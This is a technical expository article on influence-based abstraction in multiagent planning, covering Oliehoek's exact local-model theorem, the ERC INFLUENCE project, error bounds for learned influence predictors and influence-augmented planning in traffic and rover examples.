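# Frans Oliehoek's influence-based abstraction and the ERC INFLUENCE project

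## One agent's decision problem in a large system, and earlier work on influence

Influence-based abstraction is a method in artificial intelligence for planning the behaviour of one decision-maker, or agent, inside a much larger system. The agent keeps a detailed model of only the part of the system that matters to it directly, and replaces the rest with a prediction of its effect on that part. Frans Oliehoek, Stefan Witwicki and Leslie Kaelbling set out the general method in 2012 in *Influence-Based Abstraction for Multiagent Systems*, and Oliehoek later developed it at Delft University of Technology with a grant from the European Research Council.

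Influence-based abstraction is meant for problems like controlling the traffic light at one intersection in a city. The light chooses which direction gets green and is judged by the length of the queues on a few adjoining stretches of road. Each light directly affects only the traffic on the road segments next to it, which is why Oliehoek and colleagues use city traffic as an example of a system with useful structure. But when cars arrive depends on the light at the next intersection, which responds to its own queues, and those depend in turn on lights further away. A planner that ignores the network will misjudge when cars arrive, but modelling the whole network means reasoning about every queue in the city to control one signal.

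### The decision problem and its cost

Researchers describe the world by its state, a list of variables that each have a value at each time step. For the traffic light, the variables would include the number of cars on each road segment. At every step the agent takes an action, the state changes with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent usually cannot see the state itself and instead gets an observation, such as a reading from a sensor in the road, which may be incomplete or wrong. The standard model of this situation for a single agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

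To choose well, the agent generally needs its action-observation history, the sequence of everything it has done and observed so far, because earlier observations can carry information that the latest one lacks. A policy is a rule that maps this history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In a POMDP, the agent can compress its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and update the belief after each action and observation. The belief is called a sufficient statistic because an agent that acts on it can get as much reward on average as one that remembers its full history.

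With several agents, the model becomes a factored partially observable stochastic game (fPOSG). Each agent has its own actions, observations and rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do. "Factored" means that the state is a list of variables. This keeps the model compact because most variables depend directly on only a few others, and a variable's probability table grows with the number of its direct causes, not with the size of the city. If the agents are a team sharing one reward, the model is a decentralized POMDP.

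In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that finding a good plan for all agents at once is hard for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. A more modest goal is to find one agent's best response, the policy that earns it the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. A self-interested agent wants this policy. Team planners also use best responses, improving one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, then moving on to the next agent.

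Even the best response takes a lot of computation to find directly, as Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) explain in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, those agents become part of the environment, and the problem is a POMDP for one agent. But the others choose their actions based on their own action-observation histories. To predict what a neighbour will do next, the agent has to consider every history the neighbour might have, so those histories become part of the hidden state. A neighbour with two actions and two possible observations has 4^10 possible histories after ten steps, just over a million. Two such neighbours have about a trillion combinations of histories, and the agent's belief must cover each combination paired with each state of the whole system. Oliehoek and colleagues compare this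 to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about the inner workings of that person's brain and every image he or she sees.

Much of that reasoning looks unnecessary, as an example from planetary exploration shows. Witwicki and Durfee (2010), in *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs*, describe a rover that has to drive to a site on another planet and a satellite that can compute a route for it. The trip takes six hours without the route and usually three with it. In the later version by Oliehoek and colleagues, computing a route also drains the satellite's battery, which the satellite may save for other rovers, so the rover cannot count on help. But the satellite affects the rover through only one variable, whether a route plan is available yet. With the right probabilities for that variable, the rover could plan its drive without modelling the satellite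 or its battery level. Oliehoek, Congeduti and colleagues (2022), in *About ‘Influence’*, give the similar example of a new waiter, who has to anticipate the cook's timing but need not understand how the cook prepares the meal.

### Agents coupled through rewards or events

Earlier researchers made this idea precise by restricting how agents could interact. In *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (2003), Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues studied two Mars rovers that collect data without communicating. Neither rover can change the other's position, time or resources, and each sees its own situation completely. They are linked only because the value of one rover's data can depend on what the other collects. Photographs of two sides of a rock may be worth more together than separately, while a second spectrometer reading of the same rock adds little. The model lists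 pairs of events, one for each rover, with a bonus or penalty if both occur.

Under these restrictions, one rover's policy affects the other only through the probabilities of the listed events. With two pairs of events, there are two such probabilities. Given these, the second rover can add the expected bonuses to its own rewards and solve an ordinary one-agent problem. The value of each of its policies is linear in the two probabilities, so it forms a plane above the square where both range between 0 and 1. Only policies whose plane is highest somewhere on the square can be best responses. The algorithm of Becker and colleagues solves the second rover's problem at the corners of the square, finds where the resulting planes cross, solves it again at those points, and stops when no new plane appears. It then computes the first rover's best response to each policy it has found and keeps the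 best pair.

They tested this on 4,208 random problems with six sites and a 15-hour day. The algorithm needed to keep 13.3 policies on average, excluding about the hardest 7% of the one-rover problems, which needed 76 or more. Each rover could reach at least 70 situations and had two choices in each, so checking every policy would have meant checking at least 2^70. The algorithm saves a great deal of work, but the model doesn't cover the satellite and the rover, because a route plan changes how the rover's drive goes.

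Becker, Zilberstein and Lesser lifted that restriction a year later in *Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Event-Driven Interactions* (2004). In their model, an event in one agent's work, such as locking a shared resource or finishing a task that the other agent's task depends on, can change what happens next to the other agent. Their complexity bound is exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the number of dependencies, so the approach suits agents with very few dependencies between them. Each agent must still fully observe its own local state.

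Witwicki and Durfee allowed more in their transition-decoupled problems, where an agent may observe its surroundings only partially. Its local state can contain variables that nobody controls, such as the time of day, variables that the agent itself controls, and variables that another agent controls but that affect what this agent can achieve. The rover's "plan available" variable is of the last kind. The main restriction is that only one agent's actions may directly change any given variable. Agents can take turns affecting what the others can achieve, but they cannot act on the same variable at the same moment. City traffic breaks this rule because the number of cars on a road between two intersections depends on both the light that lets cars in at one end and the light that lets them out at the other.

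### Searching over influences

The practical use of these models is influence search, which looks for good joint plans by searching over the influences agents have on each other instead of over their policies. Searching over policies is hard because there are so many. An agent with two actions and two possible observations already has 2^31 deterministic policies for five steps, more than two billion, and two such agents have 2^62 joint policies.

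Many of those policies are interchangeable to a teammate. Witwicki and Durfee describe a rover that has to prepare a site before a second rover can benefit from visiting it. If the preparation can only finish at hour four, the second rover needs to know only the probability that the site is ready at that hour. Any two policies of the first rover that differ only in what it does after hour three give the same probability, so the second rover's best response to both is the same. The second rover needs more information when the constraints are looser. If the preparation can finish at any time, it needs a probability for every hour. If the weather affects the first rover's progress and both rovers can observe it, the probabilities may also depend on the weather so far.

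Witwicki and Durfee's search puts the agents in order. The first agent finds the influences it can exert by using an optimization program to look for a policy whose influence probability lies between 0 and 1, splitting the interval at the value found, and repeating until the remaining intervals contain nothing new. For each possible influence, it computes the best policy that exerts exactly that influence. The next agent builds a local model that includes the influence, then does the same for its own effect on the agents after it. The last agent affects no other agent, so it only computes a best response. The values then pass back up the chain, and each agent keeps the branch with the highest total. The resulting joint plan is optimal because every joint policy produces some combination of influences, and the search has found the best policies for each combination.

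On random two-agent problems, Witwicki and Durfee compared their influence search with two leading methods that search over policies. Influence search became much faster as the problem limited the agents' interaction more tightly, while the other methods took about the same time. They warned that influence search might help less when agents depend heavily on each other. They also ran it on ten problems with four agents in a chain, which the other two methods could not solve. An exact solution took 3,832 seconds on average. Treating probabilities within 0.1 of each other as equal cut this to 209 seconds and kept 99% of the value, which was early evidence that an approximate influence can support nearly optimal decisions.

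The search still had to visit every combination of influences. Witwicki, Oliehoek and Kaelbling (2012), in *Heuristic Search of Multiagent Influence Space*, replaced this enumeration with A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising partial solution first and discards any that cannot beat the best complete one. A* finds the optimum only if its estimates of a partial solution's value are never too low. To get such estimates, Witwicki and colleagues considered one agent at a time. They solved the agent's local problem for the early steps, where the search had already fixed the influences, and assumed that its teammates would do whatever helped it most in the later steps. A second, tighter estimate limits how much the teammates can help. For example, it takes into account that a teammate robot at least two moves away from a target cannot find it in one move.

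They tested both estimates on a problem in which two robots search a house for a target, using three floor plans. They tested only the first estimate on satellite and rover problems like the one above. In the house search, the robots receive a penalty for each move and for each time step in which the target remains hidden.

| Problem | Steps planned | Exhaustive influence search | A*, first estimate | A*, tighter estimate |
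|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, "Diamond" plan, unreliable sensors and movement | 3 | 8,871 s | 52 s | 2.4 s |
| House, "Rectangle" plan, unreliable sensors | 4 | 621 s | 412 s | 139 s |
| House, "Squares" plan, unreliable sensors | 4 | 1,716 s | 1,101 s | 168 s |
| Satellite and rover, loosest time limits | – | 573 s | 19.9 s | not run |

The gains on Rectangle and Squares are much smaller, and Witwicki and colleagues found why. Each robot's estimate was calculated as if the other robot would probably find the target, which made staying put look attractive and misled the search. When they left movement costs out of part of the estimate, the time to solve the five-step Rectangle problem fell from 4,187 to 222 seconds, but the time for the five-step Diamond problem rose from 45 to 147. Choosing the best estimate therefore requires knowledge of the particular task. All these problems had two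 agents, and the house searches covered at most five steps. The only comparison is with exhaustive influence search. Witwicki and colleagues did not run the best optimal planners that search over policies, because they expected the problems to be too large for those planners.

By 2012, influence had been used to speed up planning, but only with definitions made for particular kinds of team. None of these definitions covered agents with separate interests, or a variable that several agents change at once, as in the traffic network. Oliehoek and colleagues set out to define influence for fPOSGs in general, in a way that would include the models of Becker and of Witwicki and Durfee as special cases and still guarantee an exact best response.

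Witwicki had worked on influence for his doctorate at the University of Michigan. Oliehoek had written his doctoral thesis on planning for teams at Amsterdam, and joined Kaelbling's group at MIT in 2010. The three presented a first version of the heuristic search at a European workshop in 2011.

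## The exact method and the proof that it loses no value

The exact method starts from an fPOSG, one agent to plan for, and a fixed policy for every other agent. These policies can be of any kind, even learning algorithms. The method produces a smaller POMDP in which the agent can find its best response. Oliehoek and colleagues published the complete theory in February 2021.

### Building the local model

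The planner first chooses the local state, which must include every state variable that directly affects the agent's observations or rewards. In the rover and satellite example, the rover's local state includes its location and whether a route plan is available, but not the satellite's battery. In House Search, where two robots look for a target, a robot's local state includes its own location, the target's location, and whether either robot has found the target, but not the other robot's location.

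The agent may be unable to see some of its local state, such as the target's location. The method removes hidden variables from the model but keeps all of the agent's observations, because an agent that discards observations generally earns less reward.

Next, the planner finds where outside variables directly affect local ones. For the rover, the satellite's action (the influence source) affects the "plan available" variable (the influence destination). In House Search, the other robot's location (the source) affects the "target found" variable (the destination). Local variables with no direct cause outside the local model keep their original probability tables.

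The rover can only predict when the satellite will send a plan, and the prediction may depend on what has happened so far. Suppose the satellite's battery is equally likely to be charged or empty and stays that way. A charged satellite sends a plan with probability 0.5 at each step until it has sent one, and an empty one never does. Each step without a plan makes it more likely that the battery is empty. After t such steps, the probability that it is charged is 1/(1 + 2^t), so the chance of a plan at the next step is 0.5/(1 + 2^t). That is 0.25 at the start, then 0.167, 0.1 and 0.056. A rover that used 0.25 throughout would keep waiting even as a plan became less likely.

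The planner therefore needs a d-set, the part of the local history that is enough to predict the influence sources. Formally, a d-set D satisfies

Pr(y, h | x, h_i, D) = Pr(y, h | D).

Here y stands for the outside variables that are influence sources, h for the action-observation histories of any agents whose actions are sources, x for the local state, and h_i for the agent's own history. The equation means that once D is known, nothing else in the local model improves the prediction. The planner can check this using d-separation, a standard set of rules applied to a graph of which variables directly affect which. Efficient algorithms exist for finding a smallest d-set.

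The rover's d-set is the history of the "plan available" variable. A plan never becomes unavailable again, so the rover only has to remember when the plan arrived, if it has. House Search needs much more memory. If the target is in the kitchen and neither robot has found it, the other robot has probably spent little time there. The d-set therefore includes the history of the target's location, along with the histories of the "target found" variable and the robot's own location. In other problems, the d-set may include the agent's own past actions, because these can change the outside world in ways that later affect the agent.

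With the d-set in hand, the planner computes the influence point. For each time step, this gives the probability of the influence sources u, which consist of the outside variables y and the other agents' actions a_u:

I(u | D) = Σ_h Pr(a_u | h) Pr(y, h | D).

The sum is over the histories the other agents might have. For the rover, it gives 0.25, 0.167, 0.1, 0.056 and so on, for as long as no plan has arrived.

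The planner then averages the local transition probabilities over the sources. If x′ is the next value of an influence destination and a_i is the agent's own action, the new table is

Pr(x′ | x, D, a_i) = Σ_u Pr(x′ | x, a_i, u) I(u | D).

Every variable in this table belongs to the local model. When several destinations share a source, the planner must average over the source for all of them together. Suppose a neighbouring traffic light is green half the time, and cars arrive in both of two lanes when it is green and in neither when it is red. Averaging each lane separately would give a probability of 0.25 that cars arrive in both, but the correct probability is 0.5.

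The result is the influence-augmented local model (IALM). Its states combine the local state with the d-set, and its actions, observations and rewards are those of the original problem. The transition probabilities can differ from step to step. The planner must be able to update the d-set from its previous value and the latest local transition. Since the IALM is a POMDP, any POMDP solver can find the agent's policy. If the agent can see its whole local state, the model becomes a Markov decision process. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) analyses this case.

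### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem is that the best-response value is the same in the IALM and the global model. This holds for any finite number of steps and any fixed policies of the other agents.

The proof by Oliehoek and colleagues compares two beliefs that the agent could form from the same action-observation history. The global belief covers the full state and the other agents' histories, while the local belief covers only the local state and the d-set. They first show that both beliefs give the same probabilities for the current and next local state. They do this by splitting the global belief into the local belief and a prediction of everything outside, given the local state and the d-set. Outside variables that do not affect the next local state drop out when the prediction is summed over them. The d-set is defined so that the agent's other information adds nothing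 to the prediction of the outside variables that do affect it. This prediction is exactly the influence used to build the IALM.

If the predictions of the local state are equal, so are the predictions of rewards and observations. The agent's reward depends only on its action and the local state before and after that action, and its observation depends only on the action and the new local state.

The proof then works backwards from the last step. At that step, the value of a history is the highest expected immediate reward, which is the same in both models. At any earlier step, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the average value of the histories that may follow. The rewards and the probabilities of the next observations are the same in both models, and so are the values of the later histories, because the proof has already covered them. So every action has the same value in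 both models after every history the agent could have.

In 2012, Oliehoek and colleagues gave the general definition of influence and stated this theorem, but only sketched the proof and left out effects within a single time step. The 2021 article gives the full proof, explains how to set the initial belief and handle several sources at once, and extends the method to effects within a step. In House Search, for example, a robot should detect the target as soon as it enters the right room. Without effects within a step, the model has to use the robots' previous locations, which delays detection by one step. To predict where the other robot is now, the planner has to consider that robot's previous location and action, so the d-set must be sufficient to predict those too.

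Because the method allows effects within a step, it also covers cases where other agents directly affect the agent's reward. If the reward depends on how many other agents choose a certain action, the planner can add a variable for that number to the local state without including each agent's action.

The theorem sets the method apart from abstractions that merge states only if they have similar rewards and transition probabilities. Those abstractions would not merge the charged and empty satellites in the example above, because one sends a plan with probability 0.5 and the other never does. Other methods replace an uncertain probability with an interval and plan for the worst case. Here the interval would run from 0 to 0.5, so the rover would plan as if help never came. Influence-based abstraction can leave the battery out and still give exact probabilities, but the rover has to remember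 how long it has waited.

### How much smaller the local model is

That memory can add little computation or a great deal. Oliehoek and colleagues counted the states in both examples but did not run timing experiments. Let L be the number of places the rover can be, B the number of battery levels, and |O| the number of observations the satellite can make. The satellite has two actions. At step t, the global model has 2LB(2|O|)^t states, because it tracks every possible history of the satellite, while the local model has L(t + 2).

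With 100 locations, 10 battery levels, 10 observations and t = 5, there are 6.4 billion global states and 700 local ones. To compute the influence, the planner still has to track the satellite's battery and possible histories, which takes on the order of B(2|O|)^t operations, or 32 million here. But the number of operations is no longer multiplied by the number of rover locations, and the hard planning problem has only 700 states. The planner can also reuse the influence if the rover's own task changes but the satellite's policy and the d-set remain valid.

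The computation is exponential because the satellite may use any policy based on its full history. If the satellite instead ran a controller with K internal states, the planner could track it with on the order of BK operations per step. A five-state controller would reduce the figure to about 50.

House Search is much less favourable because the d-set contains whole sequences of locations. The table applies Oliehoek and colleagues' formulas to a 20-room house. Each robot has four movement actions, and the other robot can see its own location and whether the target has been found.

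| States in House Search, 20 rooms | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 2.6 million | 410 million | 66 billion | 10 trillion |
| Local model | 640,000 | 512 million | 410 billion | 328 trillion |
| Global model, simplified | 192,000 | 1.0 million | 5.1 million | 25 million |
| Local model, simplified | 240 | 1,280 | 6,400 | 30,720 |

From the second step on, the local model is larger than the global one. The simplified versions assume that the target stays still, that the robots start from known rooms, and that their moves always succeed. The robots can then follow far fewer sequences of locations, and the "target found" history reduces to the time when the target was found. At step 3, the simplified local model is 800 times smaller than the simplified global one, but computing the influence takes roughly 1.2 million operations. The theorem guarantees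 that the agent loses no value, but any saving depends on how much of the past the agent has to remember and how easily the planner can compress it.

### Compact influences in earlier models

The earlier models of influence stayed manageable because their restrictions limited how much memory was needed. In the 2003 rover model of Becker and colleagues, the event probabilities require no memory, because an event can happen only once and the other rover cannot observe it. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the same planning algorithm should also work when rovers see only part of their own situation.

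In the 2004 model, one agent's events change what can happen to another. The general definition gives a smaller description of this influence than the original. The original probabilities depended on an agent's private state, but they only need to depend on the history of the events. Oliehoek and colleagues expected the smaller description to make planning faster but did not test this.

Their definition also gave the first description of influence for a model of sensor networks that Nair and colleagues introduced in 2005. Each sensor chooses where to scan for an intruder, and neighbouring sensors may get a higher reward by scanning the same area. No sensor can affect the intruder's movements or another sensor's state. Given the history of the intruder's location, the influence on one sensor is the product of separate predictions for each of its neighbours. A planner could therefore work out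 each neighbour's influence separately, making influence search easier.

### Whether a team's value splits into local values

Oliehoek and colleagues also used the theory to explain value-decomposition networks, a popular method in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from experience instead of planning with a known model. Sunehag and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. The networks estimate the value of a team's joint action by adding up one term per agent, and each term depends only on that agent's history and action. Later researchers criticized the assumption that values add up.

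The 2021 article argues that the assumption is half right. It says that if every agent has a local model, the value of the team's joint policy π after the joint history h is

V_π(h) = Σ_i max over a_i of Q_i(b_i, a_i),

where b_i is agent i's local belief and Q_i is the value of its action. The value of a particular joint action does not split this way, because each Q_i assumes that the other agents follow their policies. At the start of the example above, the rover's value for driving off assumes a 0.25 chance that the satellite sends a plan. The value of the joint action "drive and send a plan" has to assume that it does. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest that the sum is still a good approximation when changing the others' next actions makes little difference to each agent's term. This could explain why methods with terms for groups of agents often do better.

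The first half of the claim depends on conditions that the equation doesn't show. The team's reward must be divided into shares that add up to the whole. In 2012, Oliehoek and colleagues did this for a standard two-agent test problem by giving each agent half. Each agent's policy must also be a best response for its own share, because the equation takes the maximum over that agent's actions. A satellite that drains its battery to help the rover may maximize the team's reward but not its own share. Equal shares avoid this conflict, since maximizing half the team's reward also maximizes the whole. But every local state must then include everything that directly affects the team's reward.

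Under those conditions, the equation holds at the start, when no agent has any history. After that, the left side depends on what all the agents have seen, while each term on the right depends on what only one agent has seen. Suppose the satellite can see its battery, one step has passed without a plan, and the team earns 1 if a plan arrives at the next and final step. Assign all of this reward to the rover. The joint value is 0.5 if the battery is charged and 0 if it is empty. The rover's local value is 0.167 in both cases, so the local values don't add up to the joint value in either case.

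The two sides agree on average, since the battery is now charged with probability one third and a third of 0.5 is 0.167. They also agree after a particular joint history if the other agents' histories add nothing to the prediction of each agent's future share, as when all agents see the same things. Otherwise they agree only if the errors cancel.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a matching result for learned value estimates (critics). With enough training, the estimates of a critic that uses one agent's history converge to the average of those from a critic that uses every agent's history. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that both kinds of critic improve the agents' policies in the same direction on average. A sum of local values can therefore be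 useful for learning even though it is not the exact value of each joint history.

### What the method requires

Oliehoek and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact influence point is intractable in general. The method also requires a model of which variables directly affect which, and with what probabilities. They suggest learning this model from data, and note that converting it into an IALM would add no error beyond any it already has.

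Someone also has to choose the local state. In 2012, Oliehoek and colleagues proved that every fPOSG has an equivalent version that meets the method's requirements, but their construction puts the entire state into every agent's local model, so it saves nothing. Without further restrictions, a usefully small local state may not exist. For example, if each robot in a cleaning team can clean any room, each local model may be as large as the original problem. Assigning rooms to robots beforehand is one remedy, though it may rule out the best joint plan.

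The 2012 paper already proposed approximating the influence when computing it exactly is too hard. Controlling a traffic light requires an accurate estimate of the traffic on neighbouring roads, but a rough estimate of the traffic on distant roads may be enough to produce that estimate.

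## Learning to predict influence: the ERC project's aims, error bounds and planning methods

Computing the exact influence point usually takes too much computation, so Oliehoek proposed learning an approximation from data. The European Research Council awarded him a Starting Grant for this in its 2017 call. The project, *Influence-based Decision-making in Uncertain Environments* (INFLUENCE), ran at Delft from 1 February 2018 to 31 January 2023 with a budget of €1,475,560.

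The project's main hypothesis was that machine learning could predict influence accurately enough for near-optimal decisions. In the grant description on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, Oliehoek wrote that there was no principled way to compute a near-optimal plan for one intersection that accounts for traffic across the whole city, and he promised to develop one. He planned to test the methods in simulations of traffic lights across an entire city and of robots picking orders in a large warehouse.

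The final report on CORDIS lists five objectives. Two were to understand formally when an approximate influence point (AIP) is good enough and to find ways to learn AIPs. The other three were to use AIPs for simulation-based planning in very large problems, in reinforcement learning, and in coordinating several agents.

Earlier work had suggested that even crude influences could be useful. In 2013, Oliehoek, Shimon Whiteson and Matthijs Spaan introduced transfer planning, which estimates the value of a large team's actions from smaller problems that include only a few of the agents and ignore the influence of the rest. The method still produced useful plans for teams of hundreds. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (2015) divides a large problem into parts and makes the deliberately optimistic assumption that the rest of the system always affects each part in the most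 helpful way. The true influence cannot be more helpful, so the result is an upper bound on the value of any plan. This bound helps researchers judge how good a plan is, but it doesn't show that an agent can act well on a crude prediction.

### Training a predictor

To train an AIP, the planner first runs the global simulator many times. The agent follows an exploratory policy, usually choosing random actions, while the other agents follow their fixed policies. At every step, the planner records the d-set and the values of the influence sources. For example, if the satellite sends the rover a plan at the third step, the run yields two records of "no plan yet, none sent" and one of "no plan yet, plan sent".

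A neural network then learns to predict the sources from the d-set. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log Î(u | D), where Î(u | D) is the probability the network gave to the values u that occurred. If the satellite sends a plan a quarter of the time, the average loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.25, so the network can learn probabilities from data that contain only outcomes. The loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

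The network is usually recurrent, so it processes the history one step at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size. It needs no separate entry for every possible d-set, and it can make predictions for histories that never occurred in training. Once the network is trained, the agent can plan in the fast local model. Training is worthwhile if the agent needs far more local simulations than the global simulations that supplied the training data.

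The method also depends on coarse predictions being good enough. Oliehoek and colleagues give the example of hikers crossing the Wadden Sea at low tide, who need to know when the lowest parts of their route will flood but not how the water moves. The difficulty of prediction varies between problems. Congeduti's *Learning Local Abstractions in Complex Decision-Making Systems* (2026) compares several kinds of predictor and finds that small recurrent networks were often accurate enough. Networks she trained on short sequences could also predict influence over longer periods, which is useful because long runs of the global simulator take a lot of computation. In related work, she and her student Victoria Catalán Pastor trained networks on real traffic data from The Hague that successfully predicted local traffic flow, but did not control any traffic lights.

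### How much value a wrong prediction can cost

Congeduti, Alexander Mey and Oliehoek studied how much reward an agent can lose by planning with an inaccurate AIP. They assumed that the agent can see its whole local state. Let V* be the best value the agent can achieve, and V(π̂) the true value of the policy π̂ that is optimal in the approximate local model. Their bound is

V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2h²|R| max over t, D of ‖I(· | D) − Î(· | D)‖₁.

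Here h is the number of steps, |R| is the largest size of a single reward, I is the exact influence and Î is the AIP. The last term is the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. The maximum is over all time steps and all possible d-sets.

The proof first bounds the loss of value in terms of the error in the local model's transition probabilities. If the L1 error of these probabilities is at most ε, the error at a single step changes the expected future reward by at most εh|R|, because the future reward cannot exceed h|R| in size. Over h steps, a policy's value in the approximate model can therefore differ from its true value by at most h²|R|ε. The approximate value may be too low for the best policy and too high for π̂, each by up to this amount. Since π̂ has at least as high an approximate value as the best policy, its true value can be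 lower than the best policy's by at most the sum of the two errors, 2h²|R|ε.

The proof then shows that the error in the transition probabilities is no larger than the error in the influence, so the influence error can replace ε. The transition probabilities are averages over the sources, so if the AIP shifts some probability from one value of the sources to another, the transition probabilities can shift by at most the same amount. They may shift by less, since different values of the sources can lead to the same next state.

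This guarantee is weak unless the predictions are very accurate. With ten steps and rewards from −1 to 1, an L1 error of 0.1 gives a bound of 20. Total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than that. When the satellite either sends a plan or does not, an error of 0.1 means predicting a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. Reducing the error to 0.01 gives a bound of 2. In general, the bound is informative only if the error is below 1/h, which is 0.02 for a problem with 50 steps.

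The bound is loose partly because the proof allows for h steps of future reward at every step. Counting only the remaining steps would replace 2h² with h(h − 1) and reduce the bound from 20 to 9. The bound would still grow with the square of the number of steps.

Congeduti and her co-authors also give a version that uses the KL divergence. The L1 error is never more than the square root of twice the KL divergence, so

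V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2h²|R| max over t, D of √(2 KL(I(· | D) ‖ Î(· | D))).

This connects the bound to the cross-entropy loss. As the KL divergence approaches zero for every d-set, so does the possible loss of value. But the divergence would have to be at most 0.00005 for every d-set to guarantee a loss of value of at most 2 in the ten-step example.

Training also minimises the average error, while the bound depends on the worst one. Suppose a network predicts perfectly except for one d-set, which makes up a thousandth of the training data and has an L1 error of 1. The average error is 0.001, but the bound is 200 in the ten-step example. The actual loss may be tiny if the agent rarely encounters that d-set, but substantial if the agent's new policy makes it common. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek expect a low average error to imply a low worst-case error in many problems, but they do not prove it.

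They also derived a bound that holds with high probability and uses frequencies measured in a test set in place of the unknown true influence. It requires enough samples of every possible d-set, which is impractical when there are exponentially many d-sets. Congeduti repeats these bounds in her 2026 dissertation and leaves a version based on average error to future work.

The bound also applies to groups of agents. If each agent's policy is optimal given an approximate influence on that agent, no agent can gain more than the bound by switching policies. With a sufficiently accurate predictor, one could therefore confirm that a set of policies is close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by switching.

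Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek trained a recurrent network on three small problems to find out whether average error is useful in practice. At different points during training, they built a local model from the network's current predictions, computed the best policy for that model and tested the policy in the global simulator.

In the rover problem, the policy was close to optimal after six passes through the training data, about when the network stopped improving. In a traffic problem with four intersections, one traffic light had to predict whether cars would arrive from the east and north. Cars leaving its intersection could return later after passing other lights. In both problems, the average cross-entropy and the average L1 error correlated well with the loss of value. For the traffic light, this correlation could be measured without knowing the optimal value, which is a constant and so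 does not affect it. In the last problem, two fire fighters protected three houses in a row, and one modelled only the two houses next to it. The value of its policy again rose as the prediction errors fell.

These results support using average error to monitor training. However, each comparison follows a network during training, when both its predictions and the resulting policies would be expected to improve. A harder test would compare fully trained networks with different errors.

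### Planning with a faster simulator

*Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (He, Suau and Oliehoek, 2020) uses AIPs to speed up POMCP, a planner that David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. Before each action, POMCP simulates many possible futures. Each simulation starts from a particle, a possible current state that fits the agent's observations. The planner builds a tree of the simulated histories, tries promising actions more often, and takes the action with the highest average return. If the simulator is slow and time is short, POMCP has to choose an action based on few simulations.

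He and his co-authors replaced the global simulator with an influence-augmented local simulator (IALS). At each simulated step, the IALS draws values for the influence sources from the AIP, which is the only approximate part of the simulator. It then uses the exact local model to generate the next local state, observation and reward, and the AIP's network updates its summary of the history. For simplicity, they gave the network the entire local history instead of looking for a smaller d-set.

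Their first test was a game in which agents sit in a circle with a chair between each pair of neighbours. At each of ten steps, every agent reaches for the chair on its left or right, and gets it only if the neighbour on that side doesn't also reach for it. The agent then observes whether it got the chair, but this observation is wrong 20% of the time. The other agents choose at random at first and later prefer the side where they have succeeded more often. The influence sources are the choices of the agent's two neighbours, however many agents are playing.

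He and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on data from 1,000 games with random actions. They compared three simulators in games with 5 to 129 agents, allowing POMCP 1,000 simulations per decision. POMCP earned about as much reward with the IALS as with the global simulator. It did significantly worse with a local simulator that treated the neighbours' choices as coin flips, so predicting the influence was important. As the number of agents grew, the time per decision barely changed with the IALS but rose quickly with the global simulator. In the smallest games, however, the IALS was slower because running the network took longer than simulating a few extra agents.

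They also varied how strongly the neighbours affected the agent. In a five-agent version, two agents who reached for the same chair could each get it with some probability. When this probability was high, the neighbours' choices mattered little, and the IALS performed almost as well as the global simulator. The gap widened at low probabilities, although the network had the same amount of training. Predictions therefore need to be more accurate in problems where the neighbours strongly affect the agent.

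The main test was a simulated grid of nine intersections, with POMCP controlling the light in the middle for 30 steps. The agent could see only whether there were cars in the four spaces around the light, and its goal was to minimise the number of cars at its intersection. The planner had between 1 and 64 seconds for each decision. In the same time, the IALS could run more than twice as many simulations as the global simulator. Planning with the IALS led to much better control when time was short, but its advantage shrank as the time limit increased.

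Some of that advantage may come from a weakness of POMCP. When none of its particles fits a new observation, POMCP has no states from which to start simulations, and in these experiments the agent then acted at random. Faster simulation produced more particles and delayed this failure. He and colleagues kept the standard method for tracking particles to make the comparison easier to interpret. A planner with a better method might gain less from the IALS.

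The traffic test also shows why influence-based abstraction can remove more than methods that leave out only variables the agent can never affect. Those methods could not remove anything here, because the middle light sends cars to other intersections and so eventually affects the whole grid. The IALS can leave out the other intersections because they affect the agent's observations and rewards only through the cars that enter or leave the agent's intersection.

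### Learning while planning

The 2020 method must finish training the AIP before planning starts, and then relies on it even where its predictions are poor. He, Suau and colleagues addressed both problems in *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (2022) by training the AIP during planning. POMCP starts with an untrained network and chooses between the global simulator and the IALS before each simulation. Results from both go into the same search tree, but only global simulations provide training data. After each episode (one complete run of the task), the network trains on all the data collected so far.

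To choose a simulator, the planner needs an estimate of the AIP's accuracy in the current situation. The ideal measure is the KL divergence between the AIP and the exact influence, averaged over the steps about to be simulated. This equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the exact influence, which is the uncertainty that remains even with perfect predictions. The planner can estimate the cross-entropy from global simulations, but the exact influence and its entropy are unknown. As a substitute, He and colleagues subtract the entropy of the sources given the full previous state. The full state contains more information than the local history, so this entropy is lower on average, and the result overestimates the error.

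The overestimate can be large. At the start of the satellite example, the exact influence is a 0.25 chance of a plan, with an entropy of about 0.56. For a simulator with access to the battery's charge status, the chance is 0.5 half the time and zero otherwise, so the average entropy is about 0.35. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have an estimated error of about 0.22.

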